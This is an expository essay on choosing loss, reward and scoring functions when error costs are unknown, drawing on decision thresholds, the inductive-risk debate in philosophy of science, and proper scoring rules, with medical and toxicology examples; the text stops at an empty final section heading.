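# Choosing loss and reward functions when the costs of errors are unknown

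## What does a loss function assume about the cost of errors?

In statistics and decision theory, a loss function assigns a number to each pair of a decision and an outcome, with higher numbers for worse results. Economists usually work with a utility function, which is a loss function with the sign reversed. Designers of agents, which are systems that take a sequence of actions, write a reward function for much the same purpose. All three specify how bad each error is, and people often have to choose them before they know how much harm the errors will do. The eventual users may be unknown, may disagree, or may meet situations that nobody anticipated. People still have to choose the numbers, because neither a statistician nor a learning algorithm can pick a best answer without some measure of better and worse.

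A decision maker who knew the outcome could choose the decision with the lowest loss. Under uncertainty, decision makers usually compare expected losses instead. A decision's expected loss is the sum of its losses under each possible outcome, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The decision with the lowest expected loss is called the Bayes action. *Statistical Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Bath, uses "risk" for the expected loss and "Bayes rule" for the best decision. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, objects to this use of "risk" because most people take the word to mean a probability.

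### From two costs to one threshold

Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and gives a probability p that the patient has pneumonia. The doctor then prescribes antibiotics or withholds them. Either choice can be a mistake. According to I.M. Matters' *CAP presents challenges for clinicians* (2024), an article for hospital and clinic physicians, untreated pneumonia can be catastrophic, and antibiotics also harm people who do not have pneumonia.

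Let H be the cost of a false positive, here a needless course of antibiotics, and B the cost of a false negative, a missed pneumonia. Correct decisions get a loss of zero. Treating the patient then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × H, and withholding treatment has an expected loss of p × B. Treatment is the Bayes action when (1 − p) × H is smaller than p × B, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B) = c.

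The threshold c is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of the two errors. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a needless treatment, c is 1/100, or 0.01. If the two errors cost the same, c is 0.5. For a patient with p = 0.2, when H is 1 and B is 99, treating has an expected loss of 0.8 and withholding treatment has one of 19.8, so the doctor should treat. If B is 1 instead, the expected loss from treating is still 0.8, but the expected loss from withholding is only 0.2, so the doctor should send the same patient, with the same X-ray, home without antibiotics.

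It can be right to treat a patient who is probably healthy. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, regards the general principle as the essence of cost-sensitive decisions. It can be right to act as if one possibility were true when another is more probable, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also proved that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every cost, changes no decision. The costs can therefore be measured in any unit, not only money. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use that freedom to set the cost of a false positive to c and the cost of a false negative to 1 − c.

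The zeros for correct decisions cause no problem if H and B stand for differences, even though a patient with treated pneumonia is still ill and still has the side effects. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the version of the model that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced into medicine, which starts from four utilities, one for each combination of treatment and disease. B is the utility of being ill and treated minus that of being ill and untreated, and H is the utility of being well and untreated minus that of being well and treated. The model's threshold, 1 / (1 + B/H), equals c.

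Mixing up differences and totals does cause trouble elsewhere. Elkan's example is a widely used table of costs for bank loans, in which refusing a good borrower costs 1, accepting a defaulter costs 5, and the two correct decisions cost 0. These entries misstate the bank's finances, because refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have defaulted. In fact the bank gains 1 from accepting a good borrower, loses 5 from accepting a defaulter, and gains or loses nothing from a refusal. With one customer for each of these four outcomes, the bank loses 4, and with four accepted good borrowers it gains 4, a difference of 8. The table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6. The table still leads to the right decisions, because the two versions differ only by an amount that depends on the borrower and not on what the bank decides. Under both,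 the bank should refuse when the probability of default is above one sixth. The mistake matters to someone who adds up the entries to calculate how much money a lending policy makes.

### What the threshold leaves out of view

Flores and colleagues prove that the best threshold equals c if the model is calibrated, meaning that events it forecasts with probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. If instead only one in a hundred patients with a score of 0.2 had pneumonia, comparing the score with c would send many healthy people home with antibiotics. The rule also assumes that each patient can be considered separately. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds cannot admit everybody above a threshold, and who gets a bed depends on who else needs one.

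Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the probability of disease and the costs of errors must not both count the same risk. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the new clot, which is also the harm that treatment is meant to prevent. Someone who uses the risk of a clot as the probability of disease, and includes it again in the cost of leaving the disease untreated, counts it twice. They instead assume the patient has the underlying condition and ask how high the risk of a new clot must be before treatment does more good than harm.

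People who never mention costs still use a value of c. Cressie points out that answering "yes" whenever a probability reaches 0.5 assumes that both errors cost the same. Using accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, makes the same assumption, because each kind of error lowers it by the same amount. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and a measure of ranking was the most common at the third, a health conference. Their objection to accuracy is clearest in criminal justice, where maximising it treats a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

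Experts' decisions reflect the options available to them as well as the costs of errors, so those costs can't be read directly from the decisions. In *Testing and Treatment Thresholds for Pediatric Pneumonia in the Emergency Department*, Geanacopoulos, Rudloff and colleagues (2024) gave 208 emergency physicians short case descriptions of children with respiratory symptoms. Half of the doctors would give antibiotics at a 66.1% probability of pneumonia, or at 58.0% once they had seen a prediction model's estimate. Put into the formula, 66.1% would mean that a needless course of antibiotics is almost twice as bad as a missed pneumonia, which few doctors would say. The likelier explanation is that these doctors could also order an X-ray. Pauker and Kassirer included the option to test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), deriving one threshold for testing and another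 for treating without a test. A low-cost test makes it worth waiting for more evidence, which raises the probability that justifies immediate treatment even though the costs of the two errors haven't changed.

### The loss inside a single estimate

A forecaster who reports one number instead of a probability has also chosen a loss function, though the choice is harder to see. Suppose an event will cause damage of 0, 2 or 20, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Forecasters can agree on these probabilities and still disagree about the best estimate of the damage.

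| Loss function | What an error costs | Bayes action | Estimate here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The square of the distance | Mean | 5.7 |
| Absolute error | The distance | Median | 2 |
| Zero-one loss | 1 for any error, whatever its size | Mode (most probable value) | 0 |
| Asymmetric linear loss | 9 per unit if too low, 1 per unit if too high | 90% quantile | 20 |

The mean is 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.7, an amount of damage that cannot occur. It minimizes expected squared error because squaring makes a miss by 20 count a hundred times as much as a miss by 2, which pulls the estimate towards the rare disaster. Under zero-one loss, the size of the disaster does not affect the estimate, because all misses count equally. An estimate of 0 is wrong with probability 0.60 and an estimate of 2 with probability 0.65, so 0 is better.

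The threshold rule also applies to the asymmetric case. A small increase in the estimate reduces the loss by 9 per unit if the damage turns out larger and adds 1 per unit if it does not, so it lowers the expected loss as long as the probability of larger damage exceeds 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. That probability is still 0.25 for estimates between 2 and 20, so the best estimate is 20. With equal penalties, the threshold is 0.5. The probability of damage above 0 is 0.60, but the probability of damage above 2 is only 0.25, so the best estimate is 2, the median.

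For a bell-shaped distribution the mean, median and mode coincide, so the choice between the symmetric losses in the table makes no difference to the estimate. The choice matters most for lopsided distributions, which are common where rare events do most of the harm. Cressie gives the example of estimating the height of a river in flood. An underestimate can leave people in houses that are about to flood, while an overestimate leads to an unnecessary evacuation. He suggests reporting the 97% quantile, based on an insurance executive's remark that about 3% of the money spent on such disasters goes to prevention and 97% to cleaning up. This is a very rough way to set the costs, because the split records how money was spent, while the formula needs the ratio of the cost of forecasting a metre too low to the cost of forecasting a metre too high. But it is at least an attempt to base the ratio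 on something. According to the Bath notes, there is not often an obvious loss function, and statisticians fall back on a generic one when there isn't.

### Reward, return and policy

In the examples so far, a loss function scores a single decision. An agent makes many decisions, and each can change what it faces next. In reinforcement learning (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the agent receives a number called the reward after each action. The return is a total over the sequence of rewards, and in the simplest case it is their plain sum (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2020). A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. Expected return has the same role here as expected loss has for a single decision, except that higher is better.

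Sutton and Barto use the example of a robot that collects empty cans. At each step it can search, wait for somebody to bring it a can, or go back to recharge, and its reward is the number of cans collected. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and somebody has to rescue the robot if the battery runs out. A rescue reduces the reward only by the number of cans the robot fails to collect in the meantime. If the rescue also takes an hour of somebody's time, the designer has to add a penalty for that hour and decide how many cans it is worth.

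### How costs can be unknown

"The costs are unknown" can describe quite different situations, and a probability distribution over costs suits some of them better than others.

A company that builds the X-ray model may not know which hospital will buy it. If it thinks a hospital with c = 0.01 and one with c = 0.5 are equally likely buyers, a distribution over c expresses that well. But using the distribution to choose one setting in advance takes more information, because an average across hospitals depends on the units of cost as well as on each hospital's ratio of H to B. Suppose a needless treatment costs 1 at both hospitals, and a miss costs 99 at one and 1 at the other. The average miss costs 50, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, and the patient with p = 0.2 is treated. Rescaling each hospital's costs to add up to 1 changes neither hospital's own decisions, but the average needless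 treatment now costs 0.255 and the average miss 0.745. The threshold becomes 0.255, and the same patient is not treated. To choose a common setting, someone therefore has to specify how one hospital's losses compare with another's, in addition to the distribution over c.

Known users can also differ in how they weigh errors. Djulbegovic and colleagues put a patient's own values into the formula as a weight on the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease, and the threshold rises in proportion to that weight. If one patient's threshold is 0.1, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold of 0.2, so a probability of 0.15 calls for treating only the first. A distribution can describe how these weights vary across a population, but it is a poor substitute for asking the patient, because any single threshold drawn from it will be wrong for some patients.

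Sometimes the cost of an error is a fact that becomes known only later. For example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, which it doesn't know when it writes its rules. With the illustrative figures in Elkan's paper, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 23%, and a $2,000 purchase when it exceeds about 3%. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) summarises work by Elkan and Zadrozny that estimates such costs from past cases, just as it estimates the probabilities. A distribution over costs works best for costs of this kind, because later data can show whether it was accurate.

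The costs of errors can be disputed as well as unknown. Guidelines for hospital patients recommend drugs against blood clots only for those at "high risk", but give no threshold. In *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculated one in several ways for 47,889 patients of the Cleveland Clinic. A model that counted only health gave a threshold of a 0.3% probability of a clot, which every patient exceeded. When the model also counted money, valuing a year of life in full health at $100,000, the threshold rose to 1.0%, which 30% of patients exceeded. The doctors' survey answers implied a threshold of 5.4%, which fewer than 4% of patients exceeded, though the same hospitals' prescribing records implied 1.25%. Some of this variation comes from the methods, and doctors who answer a survey may misjudge small probabilities. But the difference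 between 0.3% and 1.0% comes from a disagreement about whether money should count, which data from more patients will not settle. One can still put a weight of, say, 60% on the view that money should count. That weight expresses somebody's confidence in a moral position, or a compromise between camps, and people who reject the costs can also reject the weight.

A loss function can also leave out an effect because nobody thought of it. According to *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse*, the standard analysis of one patient's antibiotics ignores how the prescription adds to bacterial resistance, which harms future patients. Suppose H is 1 and B is 99, and each course of antibiotics does a further 5 units of damage through resistance, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The threshold moves from 0.01 to 0.06, so a patient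 with p = 0.03 should no longer get the drug. Once the analyst has thought of resistance, a distribution can cover the uncertainty about its size. Before that, a very wide distribution over c might happen to include 0.06, but the analyst had no reason to give that value any particular weight. Even a listed effect may not fit into c. Resistance builds up with total use, so the damage done by one prescription depends on how many other patients get one. An agent with many possible actions has more effects that its designer could overlook.

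## Can an analyst report probabilities and leave the costs to others?

An analyst who cannot list every cost could report only probabilities and let users weigh the costs themselves. The maker of the X-ray model, for instance, can supply the probability p and let each hospital apply its own threshold c. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists in general can divide the work this way. Those who doubt it think the costs of errors affect an analyst's choices well before a user sees any probability.

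### Decisions and conclusions

The statistician Abraham Wald treated inference as a choice between rules, where a rule fixes in advance which hypothesis to accept for each possible result. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives an example in which one of two hypotheses must be true and an investigator inspects a single item for some property. Two of the four possible rules each accept a fixed hypothesis whatever the inspection shows. Under the other two, the choice depends on whether the item has the property, and they make opposite choices. Given the loss from each mistake, the investigator can calculate every rule's expected loss under each hypothesis. Wald thought that investigators often have no prior probabilities for the hypotheses, so he proposed choosing the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. Leonard Savage did allow personal probabilities.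 Kyburg, in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, describes Savage's whole theory as resting on the principle that a rational agent tries to maximize expected utility. Both Wald and Savage needed a loss function to rank the rules.

Ronald Fisher objected to assigning costs to errors in scientific research. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) complained that people had reinterpreted scientific tests of significance as "some kind of acceptance procedure". In an acceptance procedure, a factory inspects a few ball bearings from a batch, then keeps the batch or sends it back. The factory can estimate how much money it would lose by keeping a bad batch or returning a good one. A scientist who publishes a finding about soil chemistry doesn't know who will use it or for what, and Fisher thought nobody could assign costs to errors whose consequences nobody can foresee.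 In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, Neyman (1956) replied, among other things, that the idea of a cost function for faulty judgments was an old one, due to Laplace and then Gauss. That is a fair historical point, but it doesn't help the soil chemist assign the costs.

Part of the dispute was over what "decision" means. *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (Birnbaum, 1977) distinguishes a behavioural sense, in which someone actually sends a batch back, from an evidential sense, in which a researcher writes "reject the hypothesis" to describe what the data support.

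John Tukey, another statistician, drew a similar distinction in a 1955 dinner talk, published in 1960. In *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, Lakens (2022) explains that a decision, for Tukey, means acting for the present as if something were true. People can do this on very little evidence, and even on contradictory assumptions, as when someone books a holiday and also buys life insurance in case they die tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement that researchers accept "unless and until unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises", and they reach it without considering the consequences. Lakens's example of a decision is a researcher dropping an idea after one disappointing study. The study might have had a 20% chance of missing a real effect, but the researcher doesn't mind because they have plenty of other ideas. For a conclusion, Tukey wanted the rates of both kinds of error to be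 suitably low.

He wanted conclusions because scientists can no longer meet in one room and pool their evidence, so they need statements that others can build on.

Choosing "suitably low" error rates means ranking the two errors, even without a particular use in mind, because with a fixed amount of data, a test that gives fewer false positives gives more false negatives. Lakens adds that researchers often build on findings that fall short of Tukey's standard because they have nothing better, and in doing so they decide that the finding is worth the risk. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We’re Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the categories of conclusion and decision clear enough as descriptions but couldn't separate them cleanly as methods.

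### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's vaccine

Philosophers know the opposing case as the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives the best-known version. He sets aside the familiar observations that scientists choose their topics and have prejudices, because a critic can reply that these things are not part of scientific method. His own argument is about something that is:

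1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgments.

People should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also asked how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had been that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

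Rudner located the judgment in the choice of a significance level, which is how often a test gives a false positive when there is no effect. This is a different quantity from c. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 are harmful. At the 5% level it wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, and if it catches 80% of the harmful ones, it flags 80 correctly. So 45 of its 125 alarms, or 36%, are false. To set the level by the costs of errors, the laboratory would also have to estimate how many chemicals are harmful. Rudner's argument still holds, but the example shows that a user can learn little about what to do from a significance level alone.

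Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would take a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should give probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable, though not certain, that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether that is probable enough depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and its intended use isn't part of the hypothesis that the batch is clean.

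Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of contamination is 0.02 and that discarding a clean batch incurs a loss of 1. Using a contaminated batch incurs a loss of 9 if it goes to monkeys and 999 if it goes to children. The veterinarian should discard a batch when the probability exceeds 0.1 and the physician when it exceeds 0.001, so the veterinarian should use this batch and the physician should discard it. A scientist who declares the batch clean misleads the physician. A scientist who rejects it to be safe leads the veterinarian to discard it, for an expected loss of 0.98 instead of 0.18. Reporting the probability lets both choose correctly. The case for reporting probabilities is stronger still for a law of nature, which bears on so many different choices that Jeffrey thought it meaningless to speak of the loss from wrongly accepting it.

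Scientists can also give conditional advice. With a 0.02 probability of contamination, for example, they can advise discarding the batch if using a contaminated one would be more than 49 times as bad as wasting a clean one. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) name Betz and Henschen among the philosophers who answer Rudner along these lines, by denying that scientists who accept hypotheses must accept them without qualification.

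Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, objects that scientists share responsibility for errors whose consequences they could foresee, because the public treats them as authorities and acts on what they affirm. That is a good reason for a scientist to make sure the physician understands what 0.02 means, but not to apply the physician's threshold to the veterinarian's monkeys.

### Does a probability need accepting too?

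Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He still counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

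MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, argues that uncertainty about a probability can be combined into a single probability, so an analyst who isn't sure about 0.02 doesn't need an endless series of probabilities, each for whether the previous one is right. If the analyst thinks the chance of contamination is either 0.01 or 0.03, and finds these equally likely, the probability of contamination is 0.02, and someone who must act now needs nothing else.

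Somebody who can wait for new data does need more than a single probability. A user with a threshold of 0.025 would use the batch at 0.02 but discard it on learning that the higher figure was right, so it could be worth paying to find out. It would not be worth paying for this if the analyst had been certain of 0.02 from the start. MacGillivray suggests reporting how far the estimate is likely to move as new data come in, and he says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already conveys its confidence this way.

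So the regress doesn't force anyone to say how bad each error would be, but a more mundane version of Rudner's point remains. An analyst has to stop somewhere, and will usually take some things as given, such as the published accuracy of the test for live virus. Jeffrey himself noticed that textbooks list Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. An analyst who attached a probability to every such assumption would never finish, which is close to Tukey's reason for wanting conclusions. But the analyst accepts each of these assumptions on the users' behalf, and one could be safe enough for the monkeys but not for the children.

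### Believing without acting

In the early 1960s, Isaac Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but questioned whether doing so involves weighing the consequences of acting on them. He argued that accepting a hypothesis as true differs from acting on it. A pharmacologist can believe that a drug is safe and still refuse to give it to a child before another trial. Only the refusal depends on how bad the harm would be if the drug were unsafe. An inquirer deciding what to believe seeks the truth and chooses how cautious to be. When a test finds no effect, the inquirer suspends judgment rather than concluding that no effect exists.

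The search for the Higgs boson fits this description fairly well. Physicists required a result that background noise alone would produce less than once in three million tries. Their reasons for such a strict standard had nothing to do with anybody's health or income. Few people outside physics stood to be hurt by a mistake, but physicists might have spent years studying a particle that wasn't there. They were also searching across many possible masses, which made a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

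Levi's inquirer still faces a trade-off, because more caution means fewer false beliefs but more questions left open. The evidence doesn't determine how many open questions are worth accepting to avoid one false belief. Douglas reports that Carl Hempel, the philosopher who coined the term "inductive risk", thought rules for accepting hypotheses make no sense until somebody assigns values to the possible outcomes. For pure research, he took those values from the aims of science, such as reliable and extensive knowledge. On this view the scientist has a loss function, but it leaves out practical consequences, such as those for children or monkeys. The statistician José Bernardo later proposed an explicit loss function for pure inference.

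Levi's distinction also helps a user less than Jeffrey's probabilities do. A regulator who has to set a limit this year can't compare "we suspend judgment" with c.

### Reading the rat livers

Jeffrey's scientist starts with a test result and turns it into a probability. Douglas mainly argues that the costs of errors can matter earlier, while scientists are still producing the data. Her example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave rats 1, 10 or 100 nanograms of dioxin per kilogram of body weight a day for two years and looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the slides of the female rats' livers.

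Pathologists have read those slides at least three times. Kociba's team reported the first reading, and Robert Squire made a second in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990, at the paper industry's request, a contractor assembled seven pathologists for a third. The three readings produced different tumour counts. New categories for liver abnormalities, introduced in the 1980s, were supposed to make the readings clearer, but the seven still disagreed. They settled the matter by voting, and called four votes a consensus. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading.

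A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide a tumour will overstate the danger, and industry will pay for unnecessary regulation, while calling them all harmless may leave the public exposed. The usual protection is to hide which dose each rat received, and Douglas agrees that this works when doubtful slides are spread evenly across the dose groups. In this study, however, most of the borderline slides came from the two higher-dose groups, which the pathologists could recognise because those doses had visibly poisoned the liver.

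Suppose 10 of 50 rat livers clearly have tumours and another 8 are borderline. The tumour rate is then 20% or 36%, depending on whether the pathologist counts the borderline livers. A statistician who receives only the first count can put a margin of error around 20%, but it will reflect the small number of rats and not the 8 doubtful slides. Jeffrey's approach can deal with this if the pathologist records those slides as doubtful. A regulator who would act at any rate above 10% then acts on either count, and one who would act only above 50% acts on neither, but for a regulator whose threshold is 30%, the decision depends on how the doubtful slides are classified. A majority vote among pathologists discards the information this regulator needs, because a slide that four of seven called a tumour gets the same label as one that all seven did.

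The same thing can happen to the X-ray model. Radiologists label the images it learns from, and cautious ones may label a doubtful shadow as pneumonia because they worry about missing a case. A model trained on their labels will give higher probabilities, and it will look well calibrated when checked against the same labels. A hospital that then applies a low c has counted the cost of a missed pneumonia twice, once through the radiologists' labels and once through its own threshold.

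### Choosing a model for low doses

After the counting, somebody still has to estimate dioxin's cancer risk at doses that nobody tested. In one model, there is a safe dose below which dioxin causes no cancer, while in the other, the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. The rats given the lowest dose in Kociba's study had no significant increase in tumours, but this is weak evidence for a safe dose because each group had only about 50 female rats. If the dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, the chance of seeing no extra cases among 50 rats would be 0.99 to the power 50, or about 60%. An effect of that size would mean 10,000 extra cases in a population of a million.

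The livers themselves provide better evidence for a safe dose. At the highest dose, every liver with cancer also showed acute poisoning, and at the middle dose 8 of 9 did. If the poisoning caused the cancers, a dose too small to poison the liver may cause none. But dioxin may cause both separately, and Douglas points out that it promotes tumours in other organs. Countries that assumed a safe dose set permitted levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. Testing more rats would help, but by Douglas's figures a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million, so deciding when to stop collecting data also depends on how serious an error would be.

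Douglas concludes that scientists should consider which mistake would be worse when they choose between the models. MacGillivray would rather they avoid choosing by running several models, varying the uncertain numbers, and passing the results to a formal decision analysis in which the values are written down for everyone to see.

This is the better procedure when there is time for it, though it moves some of the judgment into the choice of model weights. Suppose that at some dose the no-safe-dose model predicts 10 extra cancers per million people and the other model predicts none. If the limit is 1 per million, the weighted average exceeds it whenever the first model's weight is above 0.1. Honest toxicologists could easily disagree about whether that weight should be 0.05 or 0.2, because the study was too small to tell. They can choose it without considering industry or public health, and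 a careful toxicologist will try to. But a reader who sees only the final average can't check whether they did, which is a good reason to publish each model's prediction as well as the weights.

### Rounding and omission

A probability can lose information between the analyst and the user. Suppose a hospital's software rounds the risk of a blood clot to the nearest whole percent. Mittman and colleagues calculated a health-only threshold of 0.3% for giving preventive drugs. By that threshold, a patient with a 0.4% risk should get the drugs, but the screen shows 0%. A doctor with a threshold of 5.4% would withhold them with or without the rounding. Rounding changes a decision only when the user's threshold lies between the unrounded figure and the displayed one, so a designer who picks the number of decimals is guessing at the users' costs. A label such as "high risk" is an extreme form of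 rounding. The choice of score for training or judging a forecaster has a related effect, because scores differ in how heavily they penalise errors in each part of the probability scale.

The analyst also chooses which events get a probability. A test for active polio virus gives no information about other viruses in the same vaccine. If the physician later learns that a second virus might be present, she can work out how much harm it would do, but she has no probability to multiply that harm by. A pneumonia model likewise gives a hospital no estimate of the antibiotic resistance that each prescription causes.

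### Who should set the standard of evidence?

Some recent critics accept that scientists have discretion but object to letting them use it to serve social values. MacGillivray reviews a political objection, that scientists are unrepresentative of the public and have no special expertise in ethics. He also notes that they often have less freedom than Douglas supposes, because regulators' guidelines fix the significance level or the default model. The judgment then falls to whoever writes the guidelines, which he thinks is more sensible because an institution has more time and authority than a single analyst to weigh the errors openly.

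Uygun Tunç and Tunç go further and reject the argument from inductive risk altogether. They split it into the claim that science's own standards cannot settle how much evidence is enough and the claim that social values may settle it instead. They reply to the first that the argument establishes only that scientists can be wrong, not that they need social values. In their account, researchers use a significance test to judge whether the data show an effect, and they accept a theory only after several kinds of evidence have ruled out the alternatives. They reply to the second that disagreements about social values are harder to resolve than disagreements about evidence, and that bringing those values in would encourage wishful thinking and end scientific debates too early.

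Their case is convincing for research that can wait for more evidence. It is weaker for the regulator with a deadline. They acknowledge that a narrower reading of the argument covers only cases with foreseeable practical consequences, where suspending judgment is undesirable. Douglas limits her claim too. She exempts research whose errors affect nobody outside the field, such as work on the coherence of atom beams, and insists that wanting something to be true is never evidence for it.

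In practice, that leaves the disagreement in cases like the borderline slide, where a pathologist must tick one of two boxes on a form. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make. A pathologist can follow that advice without resolving the philosophical disagreement, by recording which slides were doubtful and how each was classified, so that a regulator who weighs the errors differently can recount them.

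## Which scoring rule suits a user whose costs are unknown?

An analyst who reports probabilities and leaves the costs to others still needs a way to judge those probabilities, usually a scoring rule, which is a loss function for forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the Brier score is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't. The log score is −ln p when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the lowest expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. Some natural-looking scores are not proper, such as the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Under that score, someone who believes that rain has a probability of 0.3 expects a loss of 0.42 from forecasting 0.3 but only 0.30 from forecasting zero.

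There are infinitely many proper scores, and they can rank the same two forecasters differently. This is because each proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of the losses of users with different thresholds c, as *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) proves. Choosing a score therefore means choosing how much weight to give each of those users.

### Scores as averages over users

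Measure each user's losses, as before, on the scale where a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. If the event happens, the users who failed to act are those with thresholds of p or higher, and each loses 1 − c. If it doesn't happen, the users who acted for nothing are those with thresholds below p, and each loses c. Give every threshold a weight w(c) that is zero or more, and add up the losses:

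S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc

S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc

S(p, 1) is the score when the event happens and S(p, 0) is the score when it doesn't. Schervish proved that every such average is a proper score and that, apart from some badly behaved exceptions, every proper score can be written as such an average plus a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford and others, which Schervish generalised.

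The averages are proper because forecasting an event's true probability, q, leads every user to the right decision. A user with threshold c should act when q is above c. Any other forecast, p, misleads the users whose thresholds lie between p and q, raising each one's expected loss by the distance between q and c, and helps nobody. If every range of thresholds has some weight, a wrong forecast always has a worse expected score, and the score is called strictly proper.

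Weather forecasters sometimes deliberately mislead users in this way. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) describes how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology edits its summer thunderstorm forecasts for most of the tropics. When the chance of rain exceeds 34%, forecasters raise the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%, which makes a thunderstorm icon appear in the public forecast. If the real chance is 15%, the edit misleads anyone whose threshold is between 15% and 30%.

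The Brier score comes from giving every threshold the same weight, w(c) = 2:

S(p, 1) = 2 ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²

S(p, 0) = 2 ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²

For the log score the weight is w(c) = 1 / (c(1 − c)), which cancels one factor in each integral:

S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p

S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − p)

This weight is 4 at c = 0.5, about 101 at c = 0.01 and about 1,001 at c = 0.001. It rises so steeply as c approaches 0 or 1 that its total is infinite, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out, so it can't be a probability distribution over users. A scoring rule can instead put all its weight on one threshold. The score is then the loss of a single kind of user, and for c = 0.5 it ranks models in the same order as accuracy.

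The Brier weight includes a factor of 2, so the Brier score is twice the average loss over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, if the forecast is 0.5 and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.25, while the average loss is the integral of 1 − c from 0.5 to 1, or 0.125. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two when they state this relationship as a theorem, although the proof in their appendix includes it. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, correctly equate the average loss with half the expected Brier score. The omission doesn't change how models rank, but anyone who reads a Brier score as an average loss per patient will overstate the loss by a factor of two.

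### Two forecasters of a rare event

Suppose an event happens in 1% of cases. Forecaster A always gives it a probability of 0.01%, and forecaster B always says 5%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Thresholds of misled users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.01% | 0.0100 | 0.0922 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| B: 5% | 0.0115 | 0.0807 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Correct: 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0560 | None |

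A has the better Brier score and B has the better log score. A user with c = 0.002 should act, since the true probability of 1% is above 0.2%. If this user relies on A's forecast, they don't act, and their expected loss is 0.00998 instead of 0.00198. A user with c = 0.03 shouldn't act, since 1% is below 3%. If this user relies on B's forecast, they act, and their expected loss is 0.0297 instead of 0.0097.

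B's mistake adds 0.020 to the loss of the user it misleads, while A's adds 0.008. B also misleads users over a wider range of thresholds, so it must score worse with equal weights. The log score reverses the order because it gives the user with c = 0.002 a weight of about 501 and the user with c = 0.03 a weight of about 34.

These losses are scaled so that each user's two costs add up to 1. If a false alarm instead costs both users $1, a miss costs $499 for the user with c = 0.002 and about $32 for the user with c = 0.03. A's error then costs the user it affects $4.00 on average, and B's costs the user it affects $0.67. The weights therefore have to reflect both how much each user has at stake and how many users have each threshold.

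### Choosing a score by the decisions ahead

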